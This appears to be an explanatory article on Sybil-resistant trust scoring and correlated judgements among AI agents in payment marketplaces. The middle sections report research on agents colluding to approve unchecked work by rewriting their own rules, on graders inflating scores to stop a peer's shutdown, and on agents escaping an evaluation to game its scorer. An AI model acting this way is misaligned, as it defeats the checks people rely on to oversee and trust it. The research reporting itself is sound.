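The method also misses Sybil identities when someone funds each account from a different source. It leaves out accounts whose first money came from a smart contract, but the researchers examined these separately. On Base, they found that one operator had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

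A shared funder doesn't prove that the ratings are false, either. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and most of their scores were exactly 70. This looks automated, but a score of 70 is an odd way to promote an agent. For agents there with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones typically raised the average by about 9 points. On Ethereum, it typically lowered the average by 11 points, which fits deliberate inflation better.

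Even if the method wrongly flagged many reviewers, the firm shouldn't rely on the plain average. The researchers recommend that the standard tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify, and limit the combined influence of accounts with a common funder. The limit would help until attackers started using separate funders. Ratings can already claim to have a proof of payment, but nobody checks the claim. As a result, flagged reviewers on Base gave 92.6 per cent of the ratings that made this claim, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

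### Trust as a flow

A more robust approach treats each vouch as a pipe with a limited capacity. Suppose the purchasing agent P trusts two brokers, B and C, and each link has a capacity in dollars:

- P to B: 10
- P to C: 6
- B to an honest analyst, H: 5
- C to H: 8
- B to a dishonest seller, X: 4
- C to X: 3

The maximum flow from P to H is the most trust that can reach H without exceeding the capacity of any link. B can pass on 5. C's link to H has a capacity of 8, but C receives only 6 from P, so it can pass on only 6. The maximum flow is therefore 11.

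A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no path from P to H. The links from B to H and from P to C form a cut with a total capacity of 5 + 6 = 11. Everything that flows from P to H must cross this cut, so no flow can exceed 11. We have already found a flow of 11, so 11 is the maximum. In any network, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

For X, the maximum flow is 4 + 3 = 7, and the smallest cut consists of the two links that lead into X. Suppose X's owner registers 1,000 more agents and connects them to one another with links of a million dollars each. Trust from honest agents must still pass through the original two links, so no more than 7 can reach X or any of the new agents. X can raise this limit only by getting someone on the honest side to trust it or one of its identities more. The limit depends on how much trust honest agents have mistakenly extended,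 not on the number of fake identities.

Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores that follow paths outward from one participant are Sybil-proof. A scoring method can be Sybil-proof in value, meaning X can't use fake identities to raise its own score, or in rank, meaning X can't use them to overtake an agent that was ahead of it. Maximum flow is Sybil-proof in value but not in rank.

Another network shows why. P has a link of 5 to X and a link of 4 to B. B has a link of 4 to H, and X has a link of 3 to H. H's score is 4 + 3 = 7, and X's is 5. X then transfers its vouch for H to a second identity that nobody trusts. H loses the 3 that came through X and falls to 4, so X now ranks above H with the same score of 5 it had before.

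Scoring an agent by the smallest capacity on its best single path protects both. If an agent scores higher than X, its best path can't go through X, because any path through X is at most as good as X's own best path. X therefore can't lower that agent's score. But ten brokers then count for no more than the best of them, so the firm loses the benefit of several independent vouches.

Neither score prevents X from owning many agents with decent scores. In the first network, a thousand of X's identities can each have a maximum flow of 7, because the flow to each one is calculated separately. They could fill the top of a list of sellers. If the firm risked 7 dollars on each seller with a score of 7, it could lose 7,000 dollars to one attacker.

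These results also assume fixed links, but real agents can earn new links by doing good work and then abuse them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for systems in which participants work for one another.

### Scores from payments that cost real money

Somebody has to decide the capacity of each link. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base it on past payments, which already exist and are harder to fake than ratings. They collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026, worth 6.1 million dollars in total, with a median payment of one cent.

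Their method starts from the sellers that a buyer already pays. Suppose the firm has paid a data seller, D, 4 dollars. The method finds D's other customers and looks at where else they spend money. Say that one of them has paid D 8 dollars and a new seller, N, 8 dollars, while another has paid D and N 1 dollar each. Trust then flows from the firm to D, from D to the two customers, and from them to N. Ramji and colleagues propose three scores for N:

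- The maximum flow score is 4, because the firm's link to D can carry only 4.
- The summed flow score lets each customer use the firm's 4 dollars separately. The large customer contributes 4 and the small one contributes 1, so N scores 5.
- The amplified flow score multiplies the firm's link by the number of D's customers that have also paid N, which gives 8 here, and lets those customers share it. The large customer can use all 8, so N scores 8.

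The common alternative, collaborative filtering, here just counts how many of D's customers have paid N. An attacker can defeat it cheaply by creating fake customers that each pay D a tiny amount and then pay the attacker's own seller, so the second payment returns to the attacker. Under the three flow scores, tiny payments to D bring in only tiny amounts of trust. Ramji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the attacker's score can't exceed the total its fake customers have paid to the buyer's existing sellers, however many fake customers there are.

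They tested the scores on 813 buyers that paid an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. Each method used the previous 90 days of payments to rank an average of 381 possible sellers for each buyer. The table shows how often the top recommendation was the seller the buyer chose next, and the minimum cost of putting a fake seller at the top of all 813 lists.

| Method | Top recommendation correct | Cost of attack |
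|---|---|---|
| Number of different buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to attack. A version that gives less weight to large payments was right 23.6 per cent of the time, or for about three more buyers than collaborative filtering. Pure maximum flow did badly because many sellers tied at the limit set by the buyer's own spending. Counting buyers looks secure only because a few sellers were enormously popular. Getting into the top ten by that method cost 848 dollars.

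The accuracy figures show how well each method predicts what buyers do, so a method can score well even when buyers choose bad sellers. The figures also describe an unusual group, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period made any payment in the following month, and the 813 come from those 3,656.

The 8,259 dollars is about 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so the attack would pay if the fake seller could take more than a fifth of that spending. An attacker could get a better return by choosing its victims. The largest buyer had spent 12,612 dollars, and reaching the top of that buyer's list cost 291 dollars, or 2.3 per cent of that spending. The calculation also counts every payment to an honest seller as a loss, although the attacker receives something in return. A company that needs D's data anyway would get much of its influence at no extra cost.

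### When the dishonest seller has honest customers

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues justify this by saying that such a payment would reflect genuine service rather than manipulation. That is true when the payment is made, but it doesn't show what the seller will do next.

In the example, suppose D's two other customers are honest, and N served them well to build a reputation. N has paid D nothing, so according to the proof its score should be zero, but its amplified flow score is 8. N has also earned 9 dollars without spending any money on the attack. If it now starts selling invented data, its score will stay high until its old customers' payments drop out of the 90-day period.

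Spies in the EigenTrust simulations used a similar strategy, and so did the developer behind the XZ attack. A score based on payments can't prevent it, because a payment shows only that someone bought something, even if it disappointed them. The firm still needs the deposits and direct checks described earlier, especially before it gives a seller a much larger job than any the seller has done.

Another assumption is that the attacker doesn't own any seller that the buyer already uses. Suppose it owns D, a cheap and good data service. Its fake customers can then pay D as much as they like, because the money returns to the attacker. If 100 fake customers each pay 4 dollars to D and 4 dollars to a second seller, the second seller gets a summed or amplified flow score of 400. At the study's average fee of 1.7 cents, the 200 payments cost 3.40 dollars in fees. The maximum flow score would still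 be 4, since it can't exceed what the firm has spent. This limit is a good reason to keep the maximum flow score as a check on the others, even though it ranks sellers poorly.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This gave the best accuracy, 25.5 per cent, and an attacker can't speed it up with money, because faking thirty days of payments takes thirty days. They left it out of the cost comparison because there is no obvious way to express the delay in dollars. The delay could be as useful to a firm as the cost to the attacker, since it gives people time to notice a fraud.

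### Turning a score into a limit on payments

A thousand identities that each have a score of 7 are dangerous if the firm treats the scores separately. *AgentValve* avoids this by reserving capacity whenever someone makes a payment. It adapts an idea from Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces, to payments between agents on a blockchain.

In the first network, suppose P wants to pay X 5 dollars. A program finds a route, for example 4 dollars through B and 1 dollar through C. A contract on the blockchain checks that every link has enough capacity, makes the payment, and reserves the capacity the route used. The money goes directly to X, and the brokers' links only determine whether the contract allows the payment. The link from B to X is now full, and the link from C to X has 2 dollars left. If P then tries to pay 3 dollars to another of X's identities, the contract rejects the payment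 because all X's identities are behind the same two links.

What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- After positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, it permanently removes the capacity that the payment used.

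At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to dishonest ones through payments than the capacity of the cut between them. This limit covers all honest buyers and all of the attacker's identities together. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the possible loss grew to 10,000 times the original when each identity's reputation could authorise payments separately, but didn't grow under AgentValve. The researchers had designed the comparison rules to produce this growth, so the test mainly confirms that the program does what the proof requires.

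The limit caps how much is at risk at any one time, but losses can add up. Suppose X sells bad market data, the deadline for feedback is a week, and the firm takes six months to discover the problem. Each week the contract releases the capacity, and X can take another 7 dollars. After 26 weeks the firm has lost 182 dollars, although it never had more than 7 at risk at once. A longer deadline would reduce the loss, but it would also tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

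Good work also raises the limit. If P pays X 7 dollars and is satisfied, X gets a new direct link of 7, and the cut grows to 14. If P then buys 14 dollars' worth and is satisfied again, the cut grows to 28. After five satisfactory jobs, each as large as the limit allows, the cut is 224 dollars, and X has received 217 dollars for honest work. X could then take 224 dollars at once. A seller can therefore still build up trust and then cheat under AgentValve, but the possible loss stays in proportion to what satisfied buyers have already paid. A firm that finds 224 dollars too much could set a lower ceiling.

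Each payment also carries a fee. Admitting a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in the *Anduin* data was one cent. For now, the system makes more sense for market reports than for single data requests. (A malicious buyer can also use up other agents' capacity with false negative feedback, which AgentValve restricts by limiting the length of paths.)

### The TrustChain draft

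Maximum flow has also appeared in a proposed internet standard. Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, describes a system in which both parties to a job sign a record of it and each keeps a copy. It is an individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it. An agent's score is

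connectivity × integrity × diversity.

Connectivity comes from the maximum flow from a set of trusted seeds to the agent. Integrity is the share of the agent's own records that are in order before the first gap or broken signature. Diversity rises with the number of different partners, up to five. An agent scores zero if no flow reaches it from the seeds, however tidy its records are. Iftode calls this rule the Sybil gate. It provides most of the protection against fake identities, since an attacker can easily produce tidy records and five fake partners. Without seeds, the score consists of integrity alone, and Iftode acknowledges that it then offers no protection against Sybil identities.

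The draft needs more work before anyone relies on it. Its formula expresses the flow as a fraction between 0 and 1, then divides it by 3 to get connectivity, so no agent except a seed can score above one third. This looks like a mistake, because the draft describes the 3 as the number of independent paths an agent needs for full credit. The links also count jobs regardless of how they turned out. If a seed buys from a cheat and both sign the record, the cheat's score can go up.

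Iftode allows the method in *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) as an alternative to maximum flow. It works much like the wandering visitor in EigenTrust, with 10,000 random walks from the seeds, so fake identities can still gain something. Iftode expects this method to treat honest agents with few links better than maximum flow does.

### The price for newcomers

All these methods give an honest newcomer the same score as a new Sybil identity, because neither has any links. *Anduin* can't rate a seller until the seller has received a payment from another customer of the buyer's existing sellers. Even among established sellers, its list omitted the one the buyer chose next for about 9 per cent of test buyers. A buyer that has made no payments gets no recommendations. Iftode warns that honest agents in an isolated group may score low too.

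The *AgentValve* tests show how severe this can be in a young market. The researchers built a network from payments between owners of *ERC-8004* agents on Ethereum, and generously assumed that every past payment had satisfied the buyer. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, but only 1.8 per cent of the possible pairs of buyer and seller had any path between them. The researchers then tested 100 payments between connected pairs. Only half went through even with the loosest limits on routes, and 44 would have failed under any rules because the links didn't have enough capacity. A buyer and seller picked at random would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of being able to trade.

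That figure overstates the problem for existing customers, since 87 per cent of the payments in the data were between pairs that had already traded, but it is realistic for a new seller. In simulated markets where every agent had six outgoing links, nearly all payments went through under the loosest limits, so the problem should shrink if agents form more links. But new sellers have to get their first links before that can happen.

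If a marketplace gives every newcomer one dollar of trust for free, an attacker with 10,000 identities gets 10,000 dollars of trust, and a better formula can't prevent this. Someone has to pay for a newcomer's first link, check the newcomer, or accept a risk. Under AgentValve, a new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to get a link of the same size from a trusted seed, as long as the seed has enough budget left. A 10-dollar link costs 10 dollars, so splitting one attacker into many identities doesn't make trust cheaper. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers, so whoever compiles the list controls entry.

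The firm can also take a small risk itself, for example by setting aside 50 dollars a month for trial jobs with sellers that have no links, and checking the results carefully. The 50 dollars should cover all such sellers together, because a limit of 5 dollars for each newcomer would let one attacker with a hundred identities take 500 dollars. If the firm publishes its results, other buyers have a first link to follow.

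## Checking whether the vouchers are independent: copies of one model

Suppose the firm asks ten agents about the analyst, and all ten vouch for it. Ten different companies own them, no two rely on the same introducer, and none is a Sybil identity, so they pass every check so far. Their endorsements may still amount to only one opinion if all ten companies rent the same language model.

Vouchers can be biased in the same direction for several reasons. They may make the same mistakes, or a model may favour itself and work that resembles its own. Agents that repeatedly review each other may learn to approve work without checking it, and some may coordinate on purpose. These causes need separate treatment because using several different models helps with some and does almost nothing about others.

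### What ten vouches are worth

Suppose three vouchers each get it wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose they share one fate in 60 per cent of cases, meaning that they are then either all right or all wrong, and that they err independently in the rest. The chance that all three are wrong becomes

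0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0604.

That is about 6 per cent, or sixty times as often. Adding more vouchers barely helps, because the 0.6 × 0.1 term stays the same however many there are.

The firm wants to know how likely the analyst is to be fit once everyone has vouched for it. The table assumes that half of all analysts are fit and that vouchers are wrong equally often about fit and unfit ones.

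| Vouchers, all in favour | Chance the analyst is fit, independent errors | Chance the analyst is fit, shared fate in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 91.9% |

With a shared fate, ten unanimous vouches are worth slightly less than three and hardly more than one. Ten separate judgements of a fit analyst would include at least one mistaken objection about 65 per cent of the time, so when all ten agree, this is probably one of the shared cases, in which ten vouches count as one. By the same logic, nine vouches in favour and one against would be stronger evidence than ten in favour, because the objection shows that the vouchers judged separately. Real errors don't divide so neatly into shared and separate cases, so the firm shouldn't take this result too literally, but it shouldn't find unanimity very reassuring either.

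A common shortcut is the effective number of vouchers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of vouchers and r is the correlation between the errors of two vouchers, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the shared-fate example r is 0.6, so ten vouchers are worth 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. If r were 0.2, they would be worth about 3.6. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so with r at 0.6 even a thousand vouchers are worth less than 1.7.

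The formula for the effective number comes from averaging. The average of n independent scores has 1/n of the variance of a single score. With correlated errors, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single score's, and the effective number is how many independent scores would give an equally precise average. The formula therefore suits a firm that averages ratings, but it is too optimistic about unanimous approval. Treating the vouchers in the example as 1.6 independent ones implies that they would all be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 6 per cent.

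### Shared mistakes

No one seems to have measured r for agents that vouch for other agents, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something close to it. They had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the hand ratings correlated at about 0.65. If r were that high for vouchers, ten of them would be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

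That is probably too pessimistic. Suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, and any quirk in the hand ratings would show up as an error that all 20 models shared. But even with r at 0.3, ten vouchers would count as only 2.7 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues also compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions, using public leaderboard data for 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on HuggingFace. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time on Helm and 13 per cent on HuggingFace. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human candidates would probably also match more often than chance.

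These percentages measure how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so using 0.60 as the value of r in the formula would be a mistake. A yes-or-no vouch can be wrong in only one way, so the relevant measure is how often two vouchers misjudge the same analyst.

Buying from different companies may not avoid the problem. On Helm, two models from the same company matched in their errors only 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On HuggingFace the difference was 7 points, and a shared base architecture added another 8. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate of matching errors rose by 13 to 14 points on Helm and 5 points on HuggingFace. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore share more of their mistakes than two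 average models from one company.

The models in that study are now old. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. So there is little reason to expect better models to solve this.

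*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found that models share errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Shared errors explain only part of that gap, because weak models also make the vote less accurate, and nobody knows which model is best until after the test. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. That figure is very weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions with four options.

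Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking all the others against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially some from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on every question it had got wrong itself. A broker that judges analysts against its own knowledge could overrate weak analysts built on its own model and underrate the best ones, even if it favoured neither.

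If every broker undersells the same analyst, the analyst's owner may get no work. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of that difference is justified, because poor applicants should be rejected everywhere. But some good applicants are also rejected everywhere, which hurts the employers as well.

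The model behind the firm's own agent also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how often a source's errors become the receiver's answers by multiplying the source's error rate by the average chance that the receiver adopts the wrong answers it hears. That chance is higher for a wrong answer the receiver already leans toward. So among sources that are wrong equally often, the most harmful is one whose errors match the receiver's own. If the purchasing agent and the broker run on the same model, the purchasing agent will have trouble catching the broker's mistakes.

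Vouchers built on different models can also become dependent by reading one another's opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a model answered test questions after seeing other agents' responses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it endorsed false answers 14.2 per cent of the time when it saw no other responses, 9.0 per cent when all the responses it saw were right, and 32.6 per cent when all of them were wrong. The increase from wrong responses was more than three times the decrease from right ones. Wrong responses also more than doubled the rate on two other sets of questions. The firm should have its vouchers judge separately, which is hard to ensure on a public register like *ERC-8004*, where anyone can look up the existing ratings before adding one.

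### Favouring one's own name and style

Self-preference biases errors in a predictable direction, so adding vouchers with the same preference doesn't average the bias out. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic test, a model had to put one of two model names next to each word in a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war". A model with no preference would pair its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about half the time. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87 to 98 per cent of the words.

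The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues ran GPT-4o through its programming interface, without the usual opening instruction naming it as ChatGPT. It favoured its own name for 51 to 53 per cent of the words, which is no different from chance. One line telling the model it was ChatGPT brought the preference back. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured that rival for more than 99 per cent of the words. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched when they told it that it was Claude, but its preference only weakened when they told it that it was GPT.

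The preference therefore depends on the identity given in the prompt, and a record of each voucher's base model won't fully reveal it. The effect also appeared when one of the two names was that of an invented model, Kingo. Most commercial agents are given a name and an employer in their prompt. If the preference depends on these details, two agents built on different models could favour each other because their prompts name the same company. Nobody has shown this for agents that hire each other, but it would be easy to test.

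Matching words with names is a long way from recommending an analyst. Lehr and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies with some connection to themselves, which is much closer. Instructions to be neutral did not reduce Gemini's bias in the word test, so the firm shouldn't expect much from asking its vouchers to be fair. (Language models don't normally describe an identical copy as themselves, but Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, raised the share of responses that did so from under 1 per cent to between 39 and 83 per cent by training models on different descriptions of what "I" refers to.)

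It is more useful to hide the names by sending a voucher the analyst's past reports without revealing which agent or company wrote them. The writing style may still affect the voucher's judgment, though. Earlier studies that Lehr and colleagues review found that models rate their own writing above other models'. This preference extends to models of the same family, and some of it remains after allowing for real differences in quality. A familiar style may be enough to cause it, so the firm should give more weight to specific findings, such as a wrong total in a table, than to an overall grade.

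### Learning to approve without looking

Agents can also drift into approving each other's work when they did nothing of the kind at first. Shi, Zhang and Yang demonstrated this in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), using a game that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, later analysed in detail. Two agents work side by side for ten episodes, and each episode goes as follows:

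1. Each agent solves its own task with software tools, which produces a complete log of what it did.
2. The agents exchange messages over five rounds, with at most 200 characters in each message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Each agent learns whether the verdicts were correct. Every correct verdict earns both agents 10 points. Each agent then writes a private note, which stays in its memory for later episodes.

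A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the log never arrives. Under the rules, the agents must then reject the work. Yet in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models, they began to accept each other's work without the log.

The agents didn't need to make a deal, and all the feedback they got was accurate. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In this game p was about 0.87, so accepting earned 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that obeyed the rule was told its verdict was wrong in nearly nine episodes out of ten. Typically it rejected a few times, wrote itself a note that a missing log shouldn't automatically mean rejection, and then accepted. Before they first accepted without the log, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 and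 all 100 running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule.

Punishing the acceptance of bad work is the obvious remedy, but Luo and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on p. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, accepting bad work must cost more than

(4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

extra points before it pays to reject unseen work. With p at 0.87 that is about 11 points. At 0.95 it is 36, and at 0.99 it is 196. So as agents get better at their jobs, a fixed penalty eventually becomes too small, and approving without looking pays again.

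Choosing a stronger model didn't help either. On ten sequences of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 82 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks.

If an agent approves everyone, its vouch for the analyst contains no information beyond the fact that 87 per cent of analysts are good. The agent still looks like a decent voucher to the firm, because 87 per cent of those it approves do good work and a formula based on its record would give it a referral trust of about 0.87.

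Luo and colleagues trained the habit out of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, by making the reward for a verdict depend on the evidence behind it. If the complete log had arrived, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If it hadn't, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, even when the work was correct. Rejecting therefore scores higher than accepting whenever the log is missing, whatever the value of p, and judging correctly from the complete log scores higher still. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, because a version without that reward solved fewer of them.

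After 192 practice games of six episodes each, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Both agents accepted without the log in one of the 100 episodes, compared with 65.0 per cent of episodes before training. The share of tasks solved hardly changed (87.0 per cent before and 86.5 after). When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position. The untrained partner went on accepting nearly as often as before.

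The game is artificial in some important ways. Its rule demands evidence that cannot arrive, so an obedient agent has to reject everything for ever, and a real firm would simply raise the message limit. Raising it doesn't solve the whole problem. When the log could be sent, untrained agents still accepted correct work without the complete log in 47.5 per cent of verdicts, and trained agents did so in 33.0 per cent. (In nearly two thirds of the trained agents' unsupported acceptances there, a complete log in a different format or at least 90 per cent of it had arrived.)

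Feedback is also much better in the game than in a market. The agents learn the truth after every verdict, but a broker seldom finds out how an analyst it turned down would have done, so it rarely learns that it was too strict. But a broker that earns a commission only on analysts it approves has a similar reason to stop checking. The habit of not checking may also be hard to break. Luo and colleagues cite Cahyono's *Sticky collusion* (2026), which found that agents went on accepting unverified work after the incentive had gone and a new partner had arrived.

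### Inflated grades and deliberate coordination

An agent can also misreport another's work to protect it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from a group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, one agent had to grade another, and an honest grade would have led to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the grader to prevent the shutdown. All eight models showed some form of protective behaviour, such as raising a failing agent's score above the shutdown threshold. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right.

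The protective behaviour was stronger toward agents that had cooperated with the grader, although it also occurred toward uncooperative ones. The paper reports rates of up to 99 per cent, but that is the highest rate across several kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models inflate grades or by how much.

Other researchers later repeated the experiments on five of the models. They found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size is less certain. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. They also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and found no significant difference between the two cases. This counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to other AI models in particular. The models may soften grades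 that would have drastic consequences for anyone. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Possible causes include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

If drastic consequences soften the grades, the firm should ask for a grade against written criteria without mentioning what will happen to the analyst if the grade is low. Switching to another model family is unlikely to be enough, because all eight models, from several companies, behaved protectively.

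Coordination among several agents is more serious, and it has happened outside experiments designed to produce it. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation, which should have been isolated from one another, jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass tasks that couldn't be solved. They worked together to get good marks they hadn't earned, though not by vouching for one another.

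Agents with separate owners have fewer chances to do this, though their owners could still agree to have them praise one another. That is ordinary fraud and calls for the deposits and contracts described earlier. *Breaking the Secret*, the scheme with the honesty deposit, also rewards agents that report collusion.

### Counting vouches by their overlap

The firm can record the base model and version behind each voucher, along with any company its prompt names, and then use these records to group the vouches. Suppose eight agents on one model give the analyst an average of 0.9, and two agents on two other models give it 0.5 and 0.6. The plain average of all ten ratings is 0.83. If the firm counts the eight as a single rating of 0.9, the average is 0.67. This gives the eight slightly too little weight, since copies with different prompts, tools and experience provide a little more information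 than one copy, but it is more accurate than the plain average.

Declared model names won't reveal every connection between vouchers. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. On those questions, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A firm using one voucher built on each would have believed that its vouchers came from two separate model families.

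It is therefore better to measure the overlap directly. Suppose the firm gives two vouchers the same 200 old reports, whose quality it already knows. Each voucher misjudges 20 of them, and 11 of those are the same reports. Independent vouchers would have had about 2 in common. When both have the same error rate, the correlation is

r = (share both misjudged − error rate²) ÷ (error rate × (1 − error rate)),

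which here is (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.5. Ten vouchers with that much overlap are worth about 1.8. With only 50 reports, each voucher would make about five errors, and the estimate would be mostly noise. Few firms have 200 reports of known quality, so a marketplace is better placed to run the test and publish the results.

The firm may sensibly prefer a less accurate voucher if that voucher is independent. If r is 0.6, two vouchers that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will both approve an unfit analyst 6.4 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent voucher that is wrong 15 per cent of the time reduces this to 1.5 per cent. The firm will also turn away more good analysts, because both vouchers in the new pair will approve only 76.5 per cent of them, compared with 86.4 per cent for the old pair.

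The overlap also affects whether the firm should check the analyst directly. In the earlier example, two brokers with two reviewers each gave a score of 0.976, and the firm could skip a 100-dollar check if the score was above 0.95. The score falls below that threshold if the overlap makes the two brokers' sides succeed or fail together in more than about 20 per cent of cases. The résumé raters had a correlation of 0.65, and even if that figure overstates the overlap, a firm that hasn't measured its own should pay for the check.

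Mixing model families costs little and should reduce self-preference and some shared mistakes. It helps little when the best models of every family make the same mistake, or when vouchers from different families have all read the same misleading agent card. It also doesn't remove the incentive in the peer-checking game, which comes from the feedback and would be the same for two unrelated models. Asking a human specialist or comparing the seller's figures with published accounts provides a more independent check than asking another language model.

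To guard against empty approval, the firm should count a vouch only if it comes with evidence of which reports the voucher read, what it compared them with and what faults it found. A program can confirm that the voucher received the files, but not that it judged them well. Luo and colleagues accept that their method doesn't extend to rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and assessing a market report largely takes judgement. The firm should still pay vouchers partly for doing these checks, because paying them only for analysts who turn out well would recreate the incentive in the game.

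It can also mix a few reports with known faults in with the real ones. A voucher that approves everything may have an excellent record, but it will miss every planted fault. In the peer-checking game, across runs where the log could be sent and runs where it couldn't, untrained agents rejected only 25.0 per cent of defective work, while trained agents rejected 70.4 per cent.

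## Narrowing permissions at each handover

A firm will sometimes trust the wrong agent, even if it measures how far its vouching agents overlap and plants faults in their reports. Narrowing permissions at each handover limits what the wrongly trusted agent can do. It doesn't depend on judging the agent, so it works just as well for agents the firm has never heard of, but it covers less than it seems to.

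### The overlap rule

An agent should hold a permission only if the previous agent held it, the previous agent chose to hand it on, and the new agent's role needs it. For the agent at position k in the chain,

H(k) = H(k − 1) ∩ G(k) ∩ N(k)

Here H is the set of permissions an agent holds, G is the set the previous agent tries to give it, and N is the set its role needs. ∩ means the overlap, which contains only the permissions in all three sets.

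No later agent can therefore hold a permission that the first lacks. An overlap contains only what is in all of its parts, so H(k) always lies within H(k − 1). This means that H(2) lies within H(1), H(3) lies within H(2) and so also within H(1), and so on down a chain of any length.

Under the rule, a spending limit in the purchasing chain might count as permission to make payments up to that amount, so the overlap of two limits would be the smaller one.

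| Agent | What the agent or firm before it tries to give | What its role needs | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Spend $1,000, read product plans, read sales figures | All three | Spend $1,000, read product plans, read sales figures |
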